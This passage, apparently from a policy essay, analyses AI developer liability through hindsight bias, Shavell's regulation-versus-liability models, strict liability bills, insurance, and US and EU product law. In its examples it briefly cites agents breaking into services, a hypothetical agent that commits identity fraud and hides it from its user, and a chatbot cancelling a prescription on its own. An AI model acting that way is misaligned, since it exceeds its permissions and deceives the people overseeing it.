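Most of the students at the trial called the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of those at the hearing would have made. The judge's warning made no detectable difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may need to write down alternative outcomes, because the earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias had required participants to state such alternatives.

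The experiment has several weaknesses. The students decided alone, unlike a jury, and nobody told them how strong the bakery's evidence had to be. A trial may also lead people to look for someone to blame. Still, later experiments on negligence have found the same general pattern.

Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the error lies with people who judge beforehand, because they underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet. This is a serious possibility for AI, which has no long record of catastrophes to estimate from. A catastrophe might therefore correct people's estimates as well as distort them. If so, it would be right to raise the standard for the next developer, but unfair to judge the last one as if it had already had the better estimate.

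The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge shows how hard it is to set hindsight aside. The conversations that OpenAI flagged but allegedly didn't report now look like obvious warning signs. Legal scholars have raised the same concern about judging doctors who release psychiatric patients who later turn violent. To judge OpenAI fairly, an investigator would need to know how many other users had equally alarming conversations and hurt nobody. Thousands of such users would mean the signs were weaker than they now seem, while only a handful would make the criticism much stronger.

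### Near misses that reassure people

Luck can also make a careless decision look good. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, where chance helped avert a failure. They had students and NASA staff rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

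In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data about the chance of failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk, apparently because they read the near misses as a sign that the system was resilient.

People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

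The same applies to how a pharmacy writes its reports. "No customer was harmed" and "a customer nearly took ten times the right dose" can describe the same incident, but the second is much more likely to get the chatbot fixed. The report should also state whether the customer escaped harm because of a safeguard, such as a pharmacist checking every answer, or by luck, such as a pharmacist happening to overhear the conversation.

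METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol was likewise reasonable only if the monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour and OpenAI was not just lucky.

### Answering for the process or for the result

If results mislead people so easily, it seems better to have staff answer for how they make decisions. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, where people answer for what happens.

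Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. When people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. A safety team that reports to an executive who obviously wants to release the model may therefore do worse than one that reports to an outside reviewer with no known preference.

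Process accountability also doesn't improve every kind of judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in complex ones, where the pieces have to be considered in combination. It improved step-by-step analysis, which is less useful in complex tasks.

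A release decision involves both simple checks, such as whether a chatbot gave fewer than five dangerous answers in 1,000, and much more complex judgements, such as whether a model's hacking skill, internet access and tendency to exceed its instructions add up to an unacceptable risk. A developer can document every step of such a judgement and still get it wrong.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review the experimental evidence for process accountability and argue that the research has gaps, especially about relationships at work. For example, employees may take a detailed procedure as a sign that their managers don't trust them.

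The more familiar danger is box-ticking. Suppose a tester running the pharmacy's 1,000 agreed questions notices that customers are asking about a new weight-loss drug that isn't on the list. If her manager checks only whether she ran the list, she gains nothing by adding questions about the drug and may miss her deadline. If her manager judges her by injuries, she has a reason to add them, but also a reason to keep quiet about injuries nobody else has noticed. The manager could partly avoid both problems by asking her at every review what the list leaves out. The manager would still be judging her process, but wouldn't be rewarding her just for completing the list.

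### What a record says about a developer's care

Results still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey say that an outcome can fairly affect a judgement in two situations. The first is when the judge may not know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is a clue to a bad decision. The second is when the same kind of decision may come up repeatedly, so each result helps to estimate the risk of the next decision.

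To see how strong the clue is, suppose that a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, a careless one has a 20% chance, and the years are independent. The table gives the probability that a developer is careless after different records, depending on how common carelessness is among developers.

| Developer's record | If half of developers are careless | If one in ten is careless |
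|---|---|---|
| One year, no accident | 47% | 9% |
| One year, with an accident | 67% | 18% |
| Ten years, no accident | 24% | 3% |
| Ten years, accidents in three of them | 78% | 28% |

If careless developers have accidents only twice as often as careful ones, a year without an accident is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. An accident is stronger evidence of carelessness, but if most developers are careful, the one that had the accident probably is too. The evidence would be more decisive if careless developers had accidents ten times as often. Ten years of results are also much better evidence than one, though even three years with accidents wouldn't prove carelessness if it were rare. No AI company has ten comparable years, because its models and their uses keep changing.

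Defenders of judgement by results can reply that outsiders have no better evidence. They can't attend a company's safety meetings, and the company decides which tests to publish. Baron and Hershey accept that people sometimes have to judge by outcomes because they lack other information, especially when decision-makers have a motive to be deceptive about what they knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, also treats an outcome as potential evidence of a decision's quality, and criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently.

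The reply holds for a member of the public who knows only that a chatbot gave a child the wrong dose, but it weakens as the company's records come out. If the records show that a manager ignored an employee's warning about children's doses, the company was careless whether or not a child died. If they show thorough testing and no warning, the death adds much less to the case against the company.

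An accident is therefore a good reason to read a developer's records before judging its conduct. Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, so carelessness that happens to cause no harm tends to go unnoticed. An auditor could correct for this by examining a random sample of releases that caused no known harm.

The auditor could also hide the results from the people who judge the decisions. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear what happened, but jurors would guess from the trial itself that something had gone wrong. Reviewers would find it harder to guess the result if they received a mix of release files from products that hurt people and products that didn't. Hiding the result won't work for a well-known accident. The auditor could then show reviewers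 the file alongside one from a developer that made the same choice and had better luck, since people in Kneer and Machery's experiments tended to blame both sides equally when they saw the two cases together.

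## What each standard does to a developer's incentives

Before a release, a developer that expects tests will prepare for them, and one that expects to pay for injuries will try to prevent those it thinks it will have to pay for. Economists call the first pressure safety regulation and the second liability, and they compared the two long before chatbots were sold.

### Four differences between regulation and liability

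In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends mainly on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about safety to the party that might cause the harm, which works well if that party understands the risk best. Shavell gives the example of a man chopping down a tree in his garden, who knows better than any regulator how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage. A regulator may know more if judging the risk takes specialist medical or ecological knowledge. AI developers usually know their own models best, but AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that outsiders sometimes find dangerous behaviour that the developer's tests missed.

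Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Regulation doesn't have this weakness, because a company has to follow a safety rule before anyone is hurt, however little money it has.

Even a rich company may avoid paying if victims can't trace their injuries to it, if the harm appears years later, or if each victim loses too little to justify a lawsuit. In the earlier example, the person whose bank login a thief steals with an AI system's help may never sue anyone.

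The fourth factor is administrative cost. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator pays its inspectors every year.

Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. A wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot looks more like an ordinary accident, at least if the customer knows where the advice came from. A model that helps someone release a dangerous virus looks more like a serious hazard, because no company could pay for an epidemic and investigators might never trace it to the model.

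### A developer that can't pay for a disaster

A hypothetical example shows how much the ability to pay can matter. A developer is about to release a model that could cause a $100 billion disaster. The chance of disaster is 1% without precautions and falls to 1% × e^(−*x*/100) if the developer spends *x* million dollars on them, so each additional $69 million or so halves it.

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. In millions of dollars, this total is

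*x* + 100,000 × 1% × e^(−*x*/100) = *x* + 1,000e^(−*x*/100)

The total stops falling when another dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. That happens when 10e^(−*x*/100) = 1, so *x* is 100 × ln(10), or about 230. The developer should spend $230 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster. If it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it will choose this amount on its own.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows what happens when it doesn't expect to. If the harm is *h*, the company's assets are *y*, and *q* is the chance that victims sue after a disaster, the company chooses the *x* that minimises

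*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of disaster, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The table applies this formula to the example.

| What the developer expects after a disaster | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the full $100 billion | $230 million | 0.1% | $330 million |
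| It can lose only $20 billion | $69 million | 0.5% | $569 million |
| It can lose only $20 billion and has an even chance of paying | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion |

In the second case, the developer saves $161 million on care and adds $400 million to the expected harm. It makes this choice because most of the harm would fall on other people, and it hasn't broken any rule or misunderstood the risk.

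These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The developer spends nothing in the last case because its first dollar of care saves it only a dollar in expected payments. If care were ten times as effective per dollar, the same developer would spend $23 million and cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, which is still ten times the 0.01% that would then be best for society. Precautions that achieve more per dollar therefore make the danger much smaller, but the developer still takes too little care.

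The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk and cares only about its average profit. Managers may want to avoid killing people even if that reduces profit. They may also fear prison or losing their careers, and the company's value doesn't limit those penalties. On the other hand, a start-up close to bankruptcy may have far less than $20 billion to lose.

Victims sometimes fail to sue a developer that could pay, and courts could correct for this by raising damages. Shavell's rule is to multiply the harm by 1/*q*, so a developer with an even chance of escaping liability would pay double. Higher damages don't help in the last row of the table, where a developer with $20 billion already can't pay $100 billion, so ordering it to pay $200 billion would make no difference.

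### What a regulator can get wrong

A regulator could require the developer in the example to spend $230 million on care, whatever its assets, but it would have to know that this is the right amount. If it thinks the disaster would cost only $20 billion, it will require $69 million, and the public will be no safer than with the developer that can't pay.

A regulator that overestimates the harm by a factor of three will require $340 million in spending on care, which makes the total of care and expected harm $43 million higher than necessary. If it underestimates the harm by the same factor, it will require $120 million, and the total will be $90 million too high. The example therefore gives some reason to err on the strict side, though it leaves out the benefits people lose if a strict rule keeps a useful model off the market.

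Under regulation alone, companies also have no financial reason to do more than the regulator requires. As Weil points out, a company that needs approval before release has little reason to keep improving safety once it has that approval. A developer that notices a new danger after passing every test can ignore it at no cost, unless customers object or the rules make it reassess. Under liability, it would have to weigh the cost of fixing the problem against the damages it might pay.

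In the example, care is a single sum of money that a regulator can check. Real developers choose among many precautions, and they may prefer the ones that inspectors can see. For instance, a developer could get credit for testing its model on a thousand easy questions without making anybody safer.

### Why economists favour using both

Regulation and liability each have a weakness that the other can partly correct. In Shavell's formal model, some companies would cause more harm in an accident than others, but the regulator can't tell which, so it has to apply one standard to all of them. The least dangerous companies then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. If companies are also liable, the more dangerous ones have a reason to exceed the standard.

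Shavell illustrates this with companies whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, it should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results for three combinations of assets and chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets and chance of being sued | Better system if used alone | Best required spending with liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
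| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining a safety standard with liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can also set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability already makes most companies spend more than the minimum. In the last case, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so adding liability has no effect.

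Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that companies can pay for the harm they cause and that victims always sue, but that companies don't know how much care a court will demand under negligence. In the 1987 working-paper version, Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody can be sure what courts will call reasonable. Much the same uncertainty applies to advanced AI.

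This uncertainty can lead a developer to take either more care or less. Suppose the developer from the worked example can pay in full, and courts might demand any amount of care between $210 million and $250 million. The developer will spend $250 million, because a little more care makes it much less likely to be found negligent. If courts might demand anything from $30 million to $430 million, another million reduces that likelihood only slightly, and the developer will spend only about $208 million.

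A regulator can correct this shortfall with a minimum well below the right amount. If it requires $130 million, and the developer concludes that no court will demand less, a given amount of care becomes more likely to fall short in court. The developer then spends $230 million, exactly the right amount. If the developer was already spending too much, a minimum can only make things worse. In this example, uncertainty about courts reduces care far less than inability to pay, which cut it to $69 million.

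Schmitz (2000) criticises both models in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator knows the right level of care and could require it, so they don't explain why liability is needed. Shavell assumes that courts keep setting damages too low. Schmitz shows that if courts raised damages to make up for the victims who don't sue, and all companies were equally rich, one system alone would always do at least as well as both together.

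But companies aren't equally rich, and Schmitz finds that this can justify using both a minimum standard and liability. The standard controls companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, while liability makes richer ones do more than the standard requires. This argument for using both fits AI better than either of the earlier ones. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's richest companies, while a start-up that adapts a powerful open model might have almost nothing for victims to collect.

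Compensation can also fall short, for instance because the victim died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when victims are only partly compensated and can affect their own exposure to the risk, the best policy may again combine liability with safety regulation.

### Strict liability for frontier AI

Some reformers want strict liability for the most powerful models, so that victims don't have to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill, a draft law for legislators to adopt. The bill would treat frontier AI development as an "ultra-hazardous activity" if a model causes catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

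The bill would apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm, but would exempt deployers and users. A developer that lets others download a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model or by versions others build from it. The harm can come from one event or build up over twelve months, so the bill could cover a series of smaller accidents that California's SB 53 would miss.

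Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) compares advanced AI to dynamite blasting, as Weil does, because some danger remains however careful the company is. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into at least four services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Porcaro would consider making the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it both liable for the full harm, whereas the Future of Life Institute would exempt the customer.

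Porcaro admits that his argument might fail in court, because judges have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money. Critics can also point out that everyone agrees dynamite is dangerous, and that it had already killed people when courts made blasters strictly liable. No AI model has caused a catastrophe on that scale, and experts disagree about how likely one is. But a legislature can impose strict liability because it thinks the incentives are better, even if the analogy isn't exact.

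Besides the incentives, the Future of Life Institute cites the difficulty of proving carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. A milder remedy would be to keep the negligence standard but make the developer prove that it was careful.

Strict liability also affects whether a company builds a model. Suppose the developer in the worked example would earn $280 million from its model before paying for care. If it spends $230 million on care, the expected harm is still $100 million. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of that harm, so it makes $50 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million, so it wouldn't release the model. That is the right decision if nobody else benefits from the model.

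But other people often do benefit, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. If the model brings $200 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, society would gain $150 million from a release that strict liability would prevent. So whether strict liability blocks too much AI or negligence allows too much depends partly on how much of a model's value its developer can charge for.

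Negligence can also lead a developer that can't pay damages in full to take more care. Under strict liability, the developer with $20 billion to lose spends $69 million on care and still expects to pay $100 million in damages, or $169 million in total. Under negligence, it pays no damages if it meets the court's standard, so it will meet any clear standard that costs less than $169 million. If the court required $160 million of care, the developer would spend more than twice what it spends under strict liability. But if the court required the ideal $230 million, the developer would do better to ignore the standard, spend $69 million and risk bankruptcy.

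The Future of Life Institute describes catastrophes as too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Most developers couldn't absorb them either, yet the key provisions it lists include neither compulsory insurance nor a minimum level of assets. Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but it wouldn't give the developer more money to pay them. The case for strict liability is better for disasters of one or two billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay for.

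### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Weil's argument that liability doesn't require agreement about the danger needs a qualification. A court can wait to see how much harm occurs, but the developer has to decide on precautions beforehand, using its own estimate of the danger instead of the legislature's. If the developer in the worked example can pay in full but thinks the chance of disaster is a tenth of the true figure, it will spend nothing on care.

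Worryingly, a company is more likely to build advanced AI if it thinks the technology is safe. Making that company pay after a disaster would compensate some victims, but the threat of paying wouldn't have made it more careful. Shavell extends his model to a similar case, in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. If companies badly underestimate the danger, regulation works better than liability.

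Weil can reply that regulators may be just as wrong, and that their mistakes affect every company at once. Developers also learn from the cases against their competitors. If courts make one chatbot company pay for injuries to teenagers, the others have a good reason to raise their own estimates of the risk. This works for harms common enough to produce lawsuits, but it comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

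In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The economic models support Weil's view for moderate harms by developers that understand the risk and can pay for the damage. They support the opposing view for harms far beyond a developer's means, unless there is a way to ensure that the damage is paid for.

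### Liability and what developers choose to find out

Liability may also make developers less willing to look for danger, which Ramakrishnan considers especially disturbing because society relies on them to discover the risks of new models. Suppose a tester at the company that made the pharmacy's model wonders whether it gives wrong doses for children. If she runs a test and finds a problem, a lawyer may later use her report to show that the company knew, whereas if she never runs it, the lawyer has to argue that she should have.

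Strict liability weakens a developer's incentive to avoid learning about dangers, because the developer pays regardless of what it knew and might as well find the problem and prevent the injury. But it still has a reason to keep the results from outsiders, who could use them to prove that the model caused the harm. Courts applying negligence could also weaken the incentive by treating a failure to run an obvious test as careless, though this works badly for dangers that nobody outside the company has thought of.

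Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. But regulation can also discourage developers from looking for risks. If a developer has to delay a release when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to search very hard. An outside evaluator would largely avoid this problem if it had access to the model and could choose its own tests, but not if it ran only the tests the company suggested.

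### What contracts can handle

Some sceptics of AI liability think contracts can manage more of the risks from AI than advocates of liability think. A pharmacy chain that buys a model can negotiate over who pays for wrong doses and demand a lower price if it has to bear the risk. The contract can also protect people who never signed it, for instance by requiring the chain to have a pharmacist check every answer. The sceptics would rather leave these choices to the companies than to juries with little technical knowledge.

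Economic theory supports part of this. Shavell explains that if customers know exactly how risky a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller will take the right amount of care even without liability. Liability can help when customers don't know the risk. Patients who type questions into a website can't test the model first, as a large pharmacy chain can before buying it.

Contracts do the least to protect third parties. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. The victims have no contract with the developer and can't punish it by switching to a competitor.

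The Future of Life Institute also objects to contracts that make a small company cover a large developer's losses, even though the small company can do little to test or repair the model. The institute's bill would void such terms. This seems reasonable for catastrophic harm, because a company with fewer assets is even less likely to be able to pay for it. For ordinary commercial losses, the two companies can probably divide the risk better than a legislature can.

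### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has a more ambitious answer to the judgment-proof problem. In Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, or payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller incidents that could have been much worse. The developer would pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still had money.

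In the worked example, the developer can pay only $20 billion of a $100 billion disaster, so the other $80 billion doesn't affect its decisions. Suppose that small incidents with the same cause are ten times as likely as the disaster, and that the same precautions prevent both. If a court adds $8 billion in punitive damages to each small incident, the developer's expected liability rises by as much as if it could pay the other $80 billion, and it will again spend $230 million on care.

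This works only if the incidents are fairly common, which in this example means at least four times as likely as the disaster. If they were only twice as likely, the court would need to charge $40 billion for each, which the developer doesn't have. Weil accepts that his scheme wouldn't work well if developers expect warning incidents to be rare. At least one person also has to suffer an injury that a court recognises, or nobody can bring the case.

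Another problem is that a company might prevent the small incidents without making the disaster less likely. For example, a developer could stop its agents from making clumsy break-ins that victims notice, while leaving them able to carry out a serious attack. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that punitive damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one.

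A court would find that very hard to estimate, because it would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it would have been and how closely the two risks were connected. Judges and juries would make these estimates just after an incident, when hindsight bias is likely to be strong. Weil's scheme also loses one of the main advantages he claims for liability, because a court can't set the payment without taking a side in the dispute about how dangerous AI is.

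Current American law greatly limits punitive damages, so legislatures would probably have to act first. The idea is most promising for dangers that produce frequent small warnings, such as agents that exceed their instructions. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

### Compulsory insurance

Legislatures could also require developers to buy insurance. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard's announcement of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A company releasing a model with strong hacking skills would need more cover than one releasing a simple translation program.

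If an insurer covers the full $100 billion in the worked example and can see how careful the developer is, a fair premium would be $1 billion if the developer took no precautions and $100 million if it spent $230 million on them. The developer would spend the $230 million to get the lower premium, whatever its own assets. Even if the developer and its insurer could pay only $50 billion between them, spending on precautions would rise from $69 million to $161 million, and the chance of disaster would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%.

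But insurance can also make things worse. If the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, it has to charge the same premium either way. A fully insured developer then has no financial reason to spend anything on care, and the chance of disaster rises to 1%. Insurers usually deal with this by making customers pay part of the loss themselves, but that helps only up to the amount the customer can afford, the same limit that applied without insurance.

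An insurer would therefore need to inspect the developer's work and set conditions, such as outside tests before each release and limits on what the model may do. In practice, compulsory insurance would add another set of agreed criteria, written by a company that loses money if they are too weak. That financial stake is an advantage over criteria that developers write for themselves.

Insurers would still have to price coverage for disasters that have never happened, with little data. They also normally rely on claims arriving at different times, but copies of the same model can fail at the same time. An insurer that can't pay all the claims at once has the same weak incentives as the developer, so a regulator would have to check that it holds enough money.

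## How law divides responsibility along the chain of supply

An insurer can't price a developer's cover without knowing which injuries the developer would have to pay for. That is hard to predict because several companies may handle a model between its release and an injury, and the developer can often argue that the harm was outside its control.

### What "outside its control" can mean

A developer could have any of four situations in mind. Someone may have modified the model, as when the pharmacy chain from the earlier example retrains it on old customer emails and its answers become more dangerous. Someone may have misused it, for instance by tricking the chatbot into explaining how to poison a relative. The deployer may have left out a safeguard, such as having a pharmacist check every answer. Or the model may have done something nobody predicted, such as cancelling a patient's prescription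 after classifying the medicine as unnecessary.

If someone else modifies a model, misuses it or deploys it carelessly, the developer can point to that party's harmful choice. A court then has to decide whether the developer should have expected that choice and guarded against it. If an unmodified model cancels a prescription, the developer may have nobody else to point to. The developer trained the model and released it without knowing how it would behave.

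Control also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor conversations, close accounts and fix faults. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have downloaded. But the developer chose to publish them, so it isn't obvious that losing control should reduce its responsibility.

### The steps of an American negligence claim

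Each American state has its own injury law, but a victim who sues a developer for negligence must establish much the same points in all of them.

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence must show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty is clearest for physical injury and damage to property. It is more limited for emotional harm, and courts are reluctant to compensate strangers to the company who have lost only money.

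She must then prove a breach, meaning that the developer took less than reasonable care. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, little if any case law addressed how much care the developer of a general-purpose model should take.

The victim also has to prove causation, which means showing that she would probably have escaped injury if the developer had been careful. Suppose the developer left out a filter that would have blocked 40% of dangerous answers, and nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the filter would have saved her, so all of them lose, although the filter would have prevented 40 of every 100 injuries. If it would have blocked 60%, all of them could win. Some courts soften this rule, mainly in medical cases. With AI there may be a better solution for victims who have a record of the conversation, because an expert can run the missing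 filter on it and see whether it blocks the answer.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues call this concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and say courts sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. AI companies have weakened this defence by warning publicly about misuse. A developer whose safety framework discusses cyberattacks can hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. Staying silent about such risks wouldn't help a developer much, since a court can also consider what other companies and researchers knew.

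Finally, the developer may argue that somebody else's later act broke the chain of causation. Courts now tend to accept this argument only if the act was unforeseeable. A developer could therefore be liable to the poisoned relative if it had failed to take reasonable measures against such requests. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

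Porcaro would apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to advanced AI. Under this rule, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But courts typically don't apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it or given it up, so a claim would be especially difficult against a developer that had published its model's weights.

### Defects, alterations and components

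American victims can also sue over a defective product. Many courts have refused to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, though this may change for AI. Where product law applies, the victim normally has to show that the product was already defective when it left its maker. This test is easier to apply to a downloaded model, which leaves its developer at a definite moment, than to one that the developer keeps running and updating, which never really leaves.

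In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer wasn't responsible for a substantial alteration made after the sale. An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it and was crushed. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Other states are more willing to hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could foresee.

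An AI model is often only one component of a larger product. Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and this integration made the product defective. A model that recommends wrong doses to anyone who asks could be a defective component, but a sound model does not become one because a pharmacy connects it to a faulty patient database.

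An awkward side effect of this rule is that a developer takes on more liability if it sends engineers to help the pharmacy build a safe chatbot than if it only supplies the model.

### The excuse that California rules out

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't use the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the developer, a company that retrains the model and a pharmacy that uses it. It was passed as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

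The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The victim still needs an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The barred argument closely resembles some of the permitted ones. If a model cancels a prescription, its developer can't escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, but can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen a chatbot cancelling prescriptions. Both arguments rely on nobody having told the model to do it. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) notes that how courts will interpret the rule is unclear.

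AB 316 can sensibly be read to mean that an AI's independence is never a defense by itself. The defendant would have to point to what another person did, or to the limits of what anyone could have known. On this reading, a company couldn't treat its own software as an outsider who broke the chain of causation, but it wouldn't be liable for every unexpected harm.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

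European product law makes it harder for developers to avoid liability by arguing that they could not have foreseen the harm. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and both sets of rules are expected to operate for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

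Under the directive, software is now a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information isn't a product, so nobody can use the directive to sue over a mistake in an e-book. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the better view is probably that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, but a developer might argue that the answer is only information. Courts will have to settle this.

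A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how people can be expected to use it, including some foreseeable misuse, and whether it can learn after its release. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe simply by listing everything that might go wrong.

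A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. A developer that runs its own chatbot would therefore remain liable for a defect that an update introduced two years after launch.

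Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough, so it can't use this defence if it could have found the wrong doses by testing questions about children but never did. Member states may remove this defence for certain types of product.

Someone else's misconduct doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a developer's chatbot, the developer still has to pay the victim in full. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment, for instance if they failed to install a security update.

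### Who becomes the manufacturer after a change

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, is treated as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

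The company that made the modification can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it didn't change. If the pharmacy retrains the chatbot to answer in Hungarian and the chatbot then gives a wrong dose, the pharmacy would have to prove that the retraining didn't introduce the error. This could be hard, because retraining can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the new data. The pharmacy could start by checking whether the original model makes the same error when given the same question.

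The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The component maker can defend itself by proving that the defect resulted from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

### How victims can prove a defect

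Victims rarely know how a model works, so the directive makes their cases easier to prove. Once a victim shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

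The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult. The victim then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

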